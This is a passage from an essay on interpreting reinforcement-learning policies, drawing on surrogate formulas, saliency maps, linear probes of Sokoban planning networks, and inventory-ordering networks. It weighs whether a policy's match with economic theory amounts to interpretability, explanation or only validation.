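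The researchers also trained a *Kolmogorov–Arnold network*, which passes each input through a learned curve. With only one layer, the network adds the results, so anyone can plot the effect of each input. A formula fitted to its curves responded to Internet losses in the same direction as the other formula, but much less strongly. Over the simulation's range of losses, from 0 to about 0.15, it changes the action by only 0.14, while the other formula changes its numerator by 1.5. The formulas describe different networks, so both may be accurate, but they behave very differently despite their similar rewards.

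The choice of possible formulas can also affect the pattern. Singh and colleagues restricted their search to functions that they describe as monotonic, but combining such functions can produce a formula that isn't. One of their formulas for reducing losses is:

action = exp(−(11 × change in load + 10 × Internet losses)² / 4)

They interpret it as sending more traffic to the Internet link as losses rise. That is correct when load is steady or rising. But if load has just fallen by 0.05, increasing losses from 0 to 0.055 raises the action from 0.93 to 1, which favours the private link. The response reverses only if losses rise further. A researcher can check whether the network also behaves this way by varying the losses in its own inputs.

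Summaries of a policy's ordinary operation can also reveal unexpected behaviour. Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, convert network measurements into labels such as "high and forecast to drop" and record how often a policy takes each action and what reward follows. One policy allocated transmission capacity among groups of mobile users. Its most common action gave all the capacity to the group with the best connections and earned 0.73 on average, while giving that group 85% earned 0.80. Jabbari and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which partly measures fairness using the total data sent so far. As the total grows, a single allocation hardly affects the measure.

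More than one group was present in only 17% of time steps, so this comparison mixes different situations. When only one group was present, the policy had no other group to serve, so the lower reward for the full allocation may reflect those situations rather than a poor choice. Forcing each allocation in the same state would separate the two explanations.

The researchers' most useful discovery came from a policy that chose the quality of streamed video. Its inputs included eight bandwidth values (three past, one current and four forecast) and eight throughput values (seven past and one current). Its choices depended strongly on the bandwidth forecast two steps ahead and, strangely, on the throughput from two steps earlier. Both values were sixth in their lists, so the policy may have learned to rely on a position rather than a time. Jabbari and colleagues redesigned the inputs to cover the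 same period. The redesigned policy's average video bitrate was 9% higher than that of a policy without forecasts, while the original forecasting policy's was 1.8% higher. But the redesign also added forecasts of throughput and delay and used a different forecasting model, so alignment may account for only part of the improvement.

A surrogate can also supply new test cases. In a symmetrical task, a good response on one side should have a good counterpart on the other, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored rules from their surrogates and made the original policy follow them in the corresponding states. In a simulated swimming task, 61% of the attempts improved the policy's reward, by up to 4.2%. Each reliable improvement shows that the original policy had a weakness, even if the surrogate was an imperfect copy.

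### Asking which inputs mattered

*Input attribution* scores each input by its influence on a particular action. When the input is an image, researchers often display the scores as a *saliency map*, a heatmap laid over the picture. Saulières describes three ways to produce one. A researcher can blur or hide part of the image and measure how the output changes, calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or use a network with an *attention mechanism*, which gives some parts of the image more weight.

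Different methods can give different explanations of the same decision. Suppose a shop orders just enough to bring its total stock, on the shelf and in transit, up to 8 units. It has 8 units on the shelf and 8 in transit, so it orders nothing. A sensitivity score is zero for both inputs, because a small change in either leaves the order at zero. *Shapley values*, which many researchers use for tables of numbers, average the effect of adding each input over every possible sequence. Compared with a shop that has no stock, they attribute a 4-unit reduction in the order to each input. Yet setting either input alone to zero would not change the order, because the other already meets the target. To find out what happens when a delivery fails, someone has to remove the stock in transit and compute the new order.

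People also tend to read more into a saliency map than it contains. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested claims that others had drawn from such maps. In the game Breakout, for example, people had seen a tunnel through the brick wall highlighted and concluded that the policy had learned to aim for tunnels. When the researchers mirrored the wall, the highlighting did not consistently move with the tunnel. They concluded that claims based on saliency maps often fail when tested by intervention, and that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than confirming them.

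Researchers have since developed more systematic tests. Saulières describes a 2024 benchmark by Xiong and colleagues that scores attribution methods on fidelity, stability and computing time. In a 2022 test by Wäldchen and colleagues, a program plays Connect Four seeing only the parts of the board that an attribution method marks as important. If the program can still win, the method has probably identified useful information, but the test doesn't show that the original policy used that information in the same way.

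A related method looks for a small change to the state that would make the policy choose a different action. The altered state also has to make sense. In an example from the survey, a generated image intended to explain why Ms. Pac-Man moved right instead of left did not show Ms. Pac-Man.

Attribution can support a structural check by showing which inputs to examine. If the score for stock is zero across a wide range of states, the policy probably isn't following a base-stock rule. But a high score shows only that stock affects orders, not that orders fall by one unit for each extra unit of stock. A heatmap may not even show whether orders rise or fall as stock increases.

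### Comparing internal states with an optimal solution

Researchers can also ask whether a network keeps track of the same information as an optimal decision-maker. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) studied networks trained on many related tasks so that they could adapt to a new one using only their memory. The tasks were simple enough that the researchers could calculate the Bayes-optimal solution, which is based on beliefs updated correctly after each observation. They then compared the networks with this solution in behaviour and internal state.

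Predicting the flips of a coin with an unknown bias illustrates the approach. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the best estimate of the probability of heads after h heads and t tails is:

(h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

After two heads and one tail, the estimate is 3/5. Another head raises it to 4/6. The optimal predictor needs to remember only the two counts. A comparison of behaviour would check whether the network's predictions match these estimates. A *simulation test* goes further:

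1. Feed the same sequences of flips to the network and to the optimal predictor.
2. After each flip, record the values in the network's memory and the optimal predictor's counts.
3. Train a translator to calculate the counts from the network's memory.
4. On new sequences, check that the translated counts are correct and that the optimal predictor, starting from them, makes the same predictions as the network.
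5. Check that the match survives another flip. Translating the memory and then adding a head to the counts should give the same result as showing the network a head and then translating its memory.

Mikulik and colleagues found that the trained networks behaved much like the optimal solutions, and that one could approximately simulate the other. The simulation result is stronger evidence than matching predictions alone because it also compares how the two store and update information.

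A successful translation doesn't prove that the network uses the counts of heads and tails. If the network only stored every flip, a flexible translator could do the counting itself. The translator should therefore be simple, and researchers should compare the results with those from an untrained network. To find out whether the network uses the counts, they have to change that information inside the network and see whether its behavior changes.

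### Finding plans inside Sokoban networks

Research on the puzzle game Sokoban shows how to take that further step. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid, and has to look ahead to play well because a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that has no built-in model of the game and was trained on 250 million moves. The network performs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

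Earlier researchers had found that networks of this type play better when given extra time to compute, as a planner would. Bush and colleagues point out that learned shortcuts could produce the same behaviour, so they looked for plans inside the network.

They began with two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next enter it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right or never. To test whether the network represents these facts, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read the network's internal values. The network has 32 internal values for each square in each layer. A probe gives every possible answer k a score:

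score for k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 values and w_k is a list of 32 weights. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. With five possible answers, it has only 160 weights, which limits its ability to compute a plan by itself.

Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the visible board instead of the network's internal values. Because the correct answer for most squares is "never", they used a score that weights each answer equally. The probes trained on the internal values scored far higher. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to their input helped little, so the network appears to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

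The researchers then decoded the whole board after successive rounds of computation. The predicted moves often formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some examples, a path grew forwards from a box or backwards from a target. In another, the network started with a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route proved impossible. Bush and colleagues compare this process to a search that runs from both ends at once and develops several paths in parallel.

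These results show that the network contains information about its future moves, but not that it uses the information to choose them. The final step was therefore to change the represented plan. Adding c × w_k to the internal values at a square raises the probe's score for answer k by c × |w_k|², where |w_k| is the length of the weight vector w_k. For example, a researcher could strengthen "push left" at one square and watch whether the player later pushes the box left. A random change of the same size would serve as a control.

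Bush and colleagues report that changing the network's plan representations led it to form and carry out the altered plans. They also found that the network began to form plans at about the same point in training as it became able to benefit from extra computation. Together, these results support an explanation of the planning-like behaviour that observing the behaviour alone could not establish.

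Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined how another Sokoban network builds its plans. They found groups of internal values, which they call path channels, and each group represents pushes in a particular direction. A high value at a square means the network will push a box in that direction when the box reaches that square. The weights connecting these channels encode how each move changes a position, so they extend a path one square at a time from a box or back from a target. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can replace them.

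This account is more specific than a successful probe because it identifies the weights that perform each operation. Taufeeque and colleagues describe it as a partial reconstruction, so other parts of the network may also affect the choice of moves.

### From a behavioural match to a mechanism

The Sokoban researchers had to guess which internal quantities might matter. A structural check can make the search easier because the theory behind it provides a quantity to look for. For the shop with instant delivery, that quantity is the target stock level.

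Suppose a network orders as if its target stock level were 8. A researcher can train a linear probe, using products with many different targets, to read the target from the network's internal values. The data must include a range of stock levels for each target, because if every shelf were empty, the order would always equal the target and the probe might learn to read the order instead.

The researcher can then adjust the network's internal values until the probe reads 10 instead of 8, without changing the inputs. If the network uses this quantity as its target, the new order should be 10 minus the stock, or zero if the stock is above 10. If the probe has instead found a representation of the order itself, the change should add 2 units to the order at every stock level.

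| Stock before ordering | 3 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New order if the quantity is the target | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| New order if the quantity is the order itself | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Both explanations predict the same orders at stock levels of 3 and 7, so only the tests at 9 and 12 can distinguish them. The researcher should repeat the test on products that were not used to train the probe. Random changes of the same size would show whether any disturbance has a similar effect.

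If the orders follow the target prediction, the researcher has evidence that the network calculates something like a target and uses it as the theory describes. A failed test is harder to interpret, because the network may store the target in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or keep several copies, so changing one has little effect. It may also place the right orders without calculating a target.

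## Does a match count as interpretability?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that their networks' agreement with theory offers "rare interpretability". Whether it does depends partly on what "interpretability" means. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word covers several distinct ideas, and that a claim about interpretability means little until it specifies one of them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined and sorts models by Lipton's categories.

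### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton separates *transparency* (understanding how a model works) from *post-hoc interpretability* (getting useful information from a trained model without necessarily learning how it works). The table lists three forms of transparency, then post-hoc interpretability, then a broader definition from Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022).

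| Meaning | What it requires | Does a successful structural check provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time | No, because the network still performs many thousands of multiplications |
| Decomposability | Every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning | No, because the weights mean no more than before |
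| Algorithmic transparency | Guarantees about training, such as a proof that it reaches a unique solution | No, because that takes a separate proof |
| Post-hoc interpretability | Information that serves a stated purpose, with evidence that it does | Yes, if the researcher states the purpose and supplies the evidence |
| Understandability | A particular person can understand the model well enough | It depends on the person and what they need to know |

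Jiang and colleagues offer some algorithmic transparency through their mathematics rather than through the match. In a one-period setting, they prove that training approaches a point where small changes to the policy bring no further improvement. They add that guaranteeing a unique solution would need assumptions that large practical systems rarely satisfy.

Researchers who study explanations of reinforcement learning use "interpretability" loosely enough to include structural checks. Saulières applies it to methods that treat the policy as a black box and derive explanations from its observed behaviour. Zerilli (2022), by contrast, treats interpretability as a property of explanations, not of systems. That usage suits a structural check, which changes what people know about the network but not the network itself. The useful question is therefore how good an explanation the matched property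 provides.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish *plausible* explanations from *faithful* ones, which people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. For example, a developer could train a separate program to write explanations that sound like a person's. These might be very plausible, but nothing would ensure that they matched the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think such an explanation may be the worst kind for a judge who relies on a model's prediction of reoffending and believes the explanation describes how the model made that prediction.

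After a structural check, people may make three different claims about an ordering network:

- **Behaviour:** The network orders less when stock is higher.
- **Economics:** Ordering less when stock is higher pays, because an extra unit is less likely to sell.
- **Computation:** The network orders less because it works out that an extra unit is less likely to sell.

The check tests the claim about behaviour, and the theorem supports the claim about economics. Neither tests the claim about computation, but that claim is easy to believe when the other two are true. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's warning that a faithful explanation is not the same as a correct argument for solving the task. The warning applies here because the economic argument would be correct even if no network had been trained.

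Jacovi and Goldberg also advise researchers not to judge faithfulness against human-provided correct answers, because these bring in people's ideas of what the model should do. The warning applies to a theorem about the best policy, since the theorem is a rigorous statement of what the network should do. A defender of structural checks can reply that the researcher compares the theorem with what the network actually does, and that the two sometimes don't match, as with the irregular orders from Amazon's policy with delivery delays. Those orders would not have ruled out an explanation chosen only because it sounded convincing. This is a good defence of the claim about behaviour, but it doesn't support the claim about computation.

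A proof can also make an unfaithful explanation more persuasive. A manager who would question a vague explanation may accept it when mathematics supports part of it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

Jiang and colleagues also use the word "plausibility", but they apply it to the policy. They say their theoretical insights help "assess the plausibility of the learned RL solutions", which means checking whether the policy is sensible. This claim about validation is easier to defend than the claim about interpretability.

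### The case that a match explains the policy

Fleisher's account of understanding favours this answer. On this account, a person understands why something happens if they accept an explanation that contains information about its causes, and can use that information. Stock counts as a cause of orders if changing only the stock changes the order in a specific way across a range of circumstances. A researcher who varies one input and holds the others fixed tests for this. If the order falls by one unit for each extra unit of stock, a manager can work out how a surprise delivery of three units will change tomorrow's order. The manager has then learned something about causes without anyone looking inside the network.

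The simplified model then adds a reason for the pattern. It relies on false assumptions, which philosophers call *idealisations*, but scientists often learn from such models. Fleisher gives the example of vampire bats, which must feed every night and share regurgitated blood with bats that return hungry. Biologists explain this sharing with a repeated game in which bats that return favours do better in the long run, so the habit spreads. This game assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually and meet only in pairs. These assumptions are far from true, but they help to isolate the effect of returning favours from other influences on a bat's survival.

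The bat model also suggests an answer to the most serious objection, that the reason an action is good need not be the reason the network took it. The model explains why bats share food without describing a bat's brain, because natural selection favours behaviour that helps bats survive and reproduce. Training can play the same role for a network by shifting its weights towards whatever raises the reward. If ordering less at high stock raises the reward, training should produce a network that does so. The effect on reward is then part of what caused the network's behaviour, and "it orders less because that raises the reward" is a true causal explanation.

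If the reward produced the behaviour, the behaviour should be less reliable in states that hardly affect the reward. Amazon's irregular orders fit this prediction, since most were in states the policy rarely visited. The behaviour should also change when the reward changes. Jiang and colleagues found different correlations after retraining their networks on departmental goals, although poor retraining could have caused the difference. The reward doesn't explain the property if an untrained network or a fixed formula already produces it.

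Knowing how a behaviour arose doesn't tell us how it works now. We can't tell from the game how a bat recognises a neighbour that once fed it, or from the economics of holding stock how a network computes an order of 5.

### Does the simplified model represent the network?

Fleisher mainly aims to answer what he calls the rationalisation objection. Critics point out that a simple model built to explain a black box calculates its answers differently from the black box and sometimes gives different answers. They conclude that it offers a rationalisation and no real understanding. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they didn't interact and becomes inaccurate at high pressure, but someone who learns it still understands gases better.

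Fleisher was defending methods such as LIME, which alters an input repeatedly, records the black box's outputs and fits a simple formula to them. The formula represents the black box because the researcher fits it to those outputs. A simplified model of a shop also calculates differently from the network and fits it imperfectly, but the defence may not cover it, because a theorist builds the model to represent the shop and could do so without ever seeing the network.

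Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, separates these two relationships. The *model-world question* is how a model simplifies something in the world, and the *model-model question* is how an explanation simplifies another model. The theorem is initially about the world, and only the structural check gives a reason to apply it to the network.

An example from an earlier paper, Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, helps to show how strong that reason is. Thomas Schelling placed two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. The board ended up segregated, which showed how mild individual preferences could *possibly* divide a city, but not that they had divided any actual city, because institutional racism could have had the same result. Sullivan calls this gap *link uncertainty*. Researchers reduced it many years later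 by collecting evidence about people's actual preferences.

A trained network can match a theorem for reasons other than those in the simplified model, just as a city can be segregated for reasons other than those in Schelling's model. To narrow down the causes, researchers need direct evidence, such as the effect of changing the reward or the network's internal values.

In the earlier paper, Sullivan argues that people can use an opaque model to understand something in the world, provided that enough evidence links the two. Sullivan grants that a model's opacity can prevent people from understanding how the model itself works. The paper therefore supports the claim that a manager can learn about the shop without understanding how the network works, but not the claim that a match explains the network.

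*SIDEs* also offers a way to tell a useful idealisation from a misleading one. Sullivan applies a theory on which a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution failed this test. To save computing time, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, it overstated farms' share of the pollution.

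A simplified model of a shop can fail in the same way. Assuming that customers wait for out-of-stock goods is harmless if the shop almost never runs out. But when the shelf is empty and a large delivery arrives tomorrow, the right size for today's order depends on whether customers wait. The explanation "the network restocks to a fixed total" might be accurate on most days but mislead the manager on the days when one matters most.

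### The case that the network remains unexplained

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to calling a description an "explanation" if it reproduces a model's outputs without following its calculations. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its predictions with a formula that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race could imitate a tool that doesn't. Rudin proposes calling such findings "trends" or "summaries of predictions". Both terms fit the finding that "orders fall as stock rises".

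The following example shows what a summary of behaviour can miss. Two small networks use ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. The second is the base-stock network from earlier:

shortfall network: order = ReLU(8 − y)

surplus network: order = 8 − ReLU(y) + ReLU(y − 8)

The shortfall network calculates how far stock is below 8. The surplus network subtracts the stock from 8, then adds back any stock in excess of 8. Both place the same order at every stock level from zero upwards, so they earn the same reward and pass the same checks.

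| Stock, y | −2 | 3 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value inside the shortfall network | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Order from the shortfall network | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Values inside the surplus network | 0 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 12 and 4 |
| Order from the surplus network | 8 | 5 | 0 |

"It calculates the shortfall and orders that amount" faithfully explains only the shortfall network. The two networks would order different amounts if the shop started letting customers wait and recorded two units owed to them as a stock of −2. If the target is still 8, the shop should order 10. The shortfall network does so, but the surplus network orders 8 and leaves the shop two units short. Someone who had read the formulas could have predicted this before the change.

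Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give this distinction a formal definition. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the values inside the network. They set four requirements for an explanation of a network's mechanism:

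- It must concern the network itself and not the larger system around it.
- It must refer to things that really exist inside the network.
- It must trace a chain of causes from input to output without gaps.
- It must make predictions that could turn out false.

A matched property clearly meets the last requirement. It meets the first if the network alone produces the property, but some properties come from the surrounding system, as with Alibaba's formula for subtracting stock. It doesn't meet the other two, because the value of an extra unit may not appear anywhere in the network and the check doesn't trace any steps inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations by purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood", from explanations by mechanism. "The network orders less because doing so is profitable" resembles an explanation by purpose.

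This verdict is weaker than it may appear, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi are defining one research field and say explicitly that other kinds of interpretability can be useful. Lipton also allows that an interpretation may be informative without revealing a model's inner workings. People explain their decisions in this way, and the processes they use to decide may differ from those they use to explain.

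Rudin's position is less absolute than the paper's title suggests. Rudin describes a spectrum of interpretable models, from fully transparent ones to lightly constrained ones, such as models whose output is forced to increase as one input increases. If building in that constraint makes a network slightly interpretable, then proving that an ordinary trained network is monotone over the same range should too, since people then know the same thing about it. Testing the network on sampled states doesn't show that it is monotone over the whole range.

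Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research teams that studied the same type of task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, each of which had seemed valid. They also cite plausible explanations of network internals that turned out to be wrong. A researcher who rejects structural checks in favour of internal analysis still has to test the explanation it produces.

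### An explanation at one level

The middle answer is that a match explains what the network achieves and leaves open how it does so. It draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that a machine that processes information needs explaining at three levels. For the shop, they are:

- **Computational:** The goal, and why the strategy suits it. The policy balances the cost of running out against the cost of holding stock, which it can do by restocking to a target.
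- **Algorithmic:** The information the machine represents and the steps it takes. One network calculates a shortfall, while another subtracts stock and adds back the surplus.
- **Implementation:** The physical process, here the multiplication of numbers on a computer chip.

A theorem about the best policy belongs at the computational level, and a match is evidence that the network carries out that computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that we know essentially everything about a network's implementation and still don't understand its behaviour, so they want explanations at both the computational and algorithmic levels. A computational account is therefore part of the explanation, but it leaves out the algorithm.

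Sullivan illustrates the division with two programs for calculating factorials. One postpones all its multiplications until the end, and the other keeps a running product. Either program works for someone who only needs the value of 7!, but an engineer who must inspect the calculation halfway through needs the second, because only it has a usable intermediate result.

The middle answer also has a weakness, because a computational explanation includes the goal, and a match may not identify it. The earlier example of a network trained to keep the shelf near 8 units showed that the response to stock alone can't reveal whether a network's goal is profit. It is safer to call a match "validation" until someone has also tested the response to price.

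Validating a policy is useful even when it scores well. Lipton observes that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, an accurate model needs no interpretation. People want more than accuracy when a policy may be used in conditions that differ from the test, and checking it at unusual stock levels helps in those cases.

*Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) lists the philosopher Kathleen Creel's categories as functional, structural and run opacity. Creel uses functional transparency to mean knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, though the term may seem to describe what a structural check reveals. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run. A match provides none of these. The paper also cites Carlos Zednik's view that whether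 a model is a black box depends on whether someone asks a "what", "why", "how" or "where" question about it. A structural check can help answer "what" questions and, if it includes the right controls, "why" questions.

### Is it enough to predict the policy?

The shortfall and surplus networks agree on every stock level that the shop could originally record, but they reason differently. Jacovi and Goldberg write that many existing tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The two networks show that this assumption fails when the predictions cover only a limited range. The assumption would support those who define interpretability as the ability to anticipate decisions, and who may see no need for an algorithm or further detail about the network if a manager can predict every order.

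The disagreement at −2 is also a difference in behaviour, so a wider check would have found it if the researcher had thought to test negative stock. Knowing the algorithm can suggest where to look, but that knowledge is harder to get from a large network than from these two formulas.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest judging faithfulness by degree rather than as all-or-nothing. They expect that no simplified explanation will be faithful everywhere, and call for measures of how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and regions of input. Structural checks can support such limited claims. For grocery products with steady demand, a researcher can report that orders fell as stock rose in 98% of steps between 0 and 300 units, and make no claim about larger stocks or sudden surges in demand.

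Predictions also count for more when they could have proved the explanation wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer explanations that are precise, succeed on new data, and are *hard to vary*, meaning hard to adjust to fit a contrary result. The base-stock form does well on all three criteria in the instant-delivery shop. The "demand smoothing" explanation does badly as Jiang and colleagues tested it, because they could have counted either a rise or a fall in recommendations as support.

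### What a few properties leave out

A property usually describes the effect of one input, but Alibaba's ordering network has 190. Suppose a shop has 3 units in stock on Monday, and the network orders 5. On Tuesday the shop has 5 units and a promotion is coming, and the network orders 6. A manager who knows only that orders fall as stock rises would have expected Tuesday's order to be smaller than Monday's. The network may still have the property, because with the same promotion coming and only 3 units in stock, it might have ordered 8.

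We can therefore use the property to tell whether an order would have been smaller with more stock, but not to explain why the order was 6, because that also depends on the promotion, the price and the demand forecast. Rudin warns that an accurate explanation can leave out too much to make sense of the decision.

Fleisher would reply that leaving things out is often deliberate. The bat model leaves out real influences on survival so that people can see one pattern clearly. This works as long as readers know they are seeing only one pattern. A short list of properties can stand for the whole policy only if readers can work out the rest of the policy from the list and a few known orders. The base-stock form comes close to allowing this for a single product with fixed costs and demand, because only the target is missing. No published list of properties allows it for a policy that also responds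 to promotions, seasons and other products.

The main difficulty is that the effect of one input can depend on another. For example, a network might order less as stock rises on ordinary days but more before a holiday. With 190 inputs, there are 17,955 pairs that could interact in this way.

### Managers, auditors and safety researchers

By Fleisher's definition, a policy can be interpretable to one person and opaque to another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise hold that the best explanation depends on what people already know and what they want to do, including how precise an answer they need. The check establishes the same thing for everyone, but that may be enough only for some purposes.

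A store manager mostly needs to know when to overrule the policy. Rudin describes how hard this is with a black box such as COMPAS, which leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to allow for it themselves, and some may not know that it is missing. A manager who hears about a coming transport strike faces the same problem. If the policy already raises its orders when delivery times lengthen, adding more by hand would count the strike twice. A property describing how the policy responds to delivery times would help the manager decide, and knowing the algorithm as well would add little.

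An auditor needs a claim that other people can dispute. Lipton, discussing European rules on automated decisions, argues that a useful explanation should rest on propositions that could be proved false, and offer a way to change the decision if they are. "The order never rises with stock between 0 and 300 units" can be proved false by finding two stock levels in that range where the policy orders more at the higher one. The auditor would need a proof to guarantee that the claim holds across the whole range. No property of stock would support a claim that the policy didn't use some forbidden input.

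A safety researcher asks the most demanding question, which is how a network will behave in conditions that nobody has tested. Two networks that match in every test may behave differently outside those tests, as the shortfall and surplus networks do when stock becomes negative. A match gives the researcher a reason to look for a particular mechanism, such as a stored stock target, but it can't replace that search. It also gives the researcher a way to notice when a later version of the network behaves differently.

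### Testing whether readers can predict the policy

The middle answer implies that a person who knows a property should predict the policy better than one who doesn't. Researchers can test this with *forward simulation*, in which people are given an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg credit the idea to Doshi-Velez and Kim. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a similar test for mathematical formulas, a survey that asked people to choose a formula's output from several options and to answer questions about how the formula behaves as one variable changes. A question about the direction of an order is of the second type.

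For an ordering policy, the researcher could show every reader the same few example orders and divide the readers into four groups:

- The first group sees only the examples.
- The second also learns the property, such as "each extra unit of stock reduces the order by between zero and one unit".
- The third learns the property and the economic reason for it.
- The fourth receives a surrogate, such as a small decision tree.

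Everyone then predicts orders in states they haven't seen. The results depend heavily on how many examples they were given. If readers know only that the policy orders 8 units at a stock of 0, the slope limit leaves five possible orders at a stock of 4, as shown earlier. If they also know that it orders nothing at a stock of 8, the order must fall by exactly one unit at each step, so only one order is possible at a stock of 4. A researcher who used a single set of examples could therefore make the property look useless or perfect, depending on which set they chose.

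The questions should cover ordinary states, rare states and changed conditions. Changed conditions best test whether the economic reason adds anything. In the earlier shop, raising the purchase cost from 4 to 8 lowers the best target from 8 to 7. Readers with a surrogate fitted at the old cost would still predict orders up to 8. Those who understood the trade-off could predict that the target would fall or stay the same, and they would be right if the network had learned that response.

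Some readers would guess correctly without any explanation, since ordering less when the shelf is full is common sense. The test should therefore include a faulty policy, such as policy B from the first section, which orders 3 units at a stock of 12. The researcher would tell readers which stock levels the check had covered, ask how confident they were in each prediction, and score it against the policy's actual order, even when that order was bad. Readers who confidently predicted zero at an unchecked stock of 12 would have mistaken what they had learned about good policies for knowledge of this one.

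The researcher shouldn't score how well readers manage the shop. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking explanations, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system works.

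A modest experiment could be useful. If readers predicted correctly 60% of the time with the examples alone and 75% of the time with the property, about 150 independent predictions per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Several predictions from one reader provide less information than the same number from different readers, because a person who misunderstands the property will tend to repeat the mistake.

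If the property didn't improve predictions, it would be hard to call the match interpretability even in the modest sense. If it improved them nearly as much as the surrogate did, that would directly support the middle answer. If the economic reason improved predictions further under changed conditions, there would be good reason to say that the theory explains the policy's behaviour rather than merely describes it. None of these results would show how the network calculates its orders, because a reader could predict the shortfall and surplus networks equally well at every ordinary stock level.

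### What researchers can claim after a successful check

The wording of a claim should follow the evidence behind it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "In the states we tested, orders fell as stock rose." | A sweep of stock with the other inputs fixed, and the violation rate |
| "Orders never rise with stock within this range." | A proof for the trained network, or a design that guarantees it |
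| "The policy behaves this way because it pays." | The sweep, plus comparisons with untrained networks and networks trained on other rewards |
| "Knowing this property helps people anticipate the policy." | A test of readers' predictions |
| "The network calculates a stock target and subtracts the current stock." | Changes to values inside the network that alter orders as predicted |

For the shop with instant delivery, Maggiar and colleagues can make the claim about tested states for the three products they plotted. They also have some evidence that the behaviour increases reward, because the network's targets were nearly right for many other products, which would be unlikely unless the reward had shaped them. They have no evidence about how the network calculates its orders and don't claim to have any.

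Jiang and colleagues have evidence that their networks' decisions moved together, broadly as the theory suggests, and that the pattern changed with the training goals. This supports calling the policy plausible, in their sense of the word. Before they could call it interpretable, it would need to pass perturbation tests like those proposed earlier.
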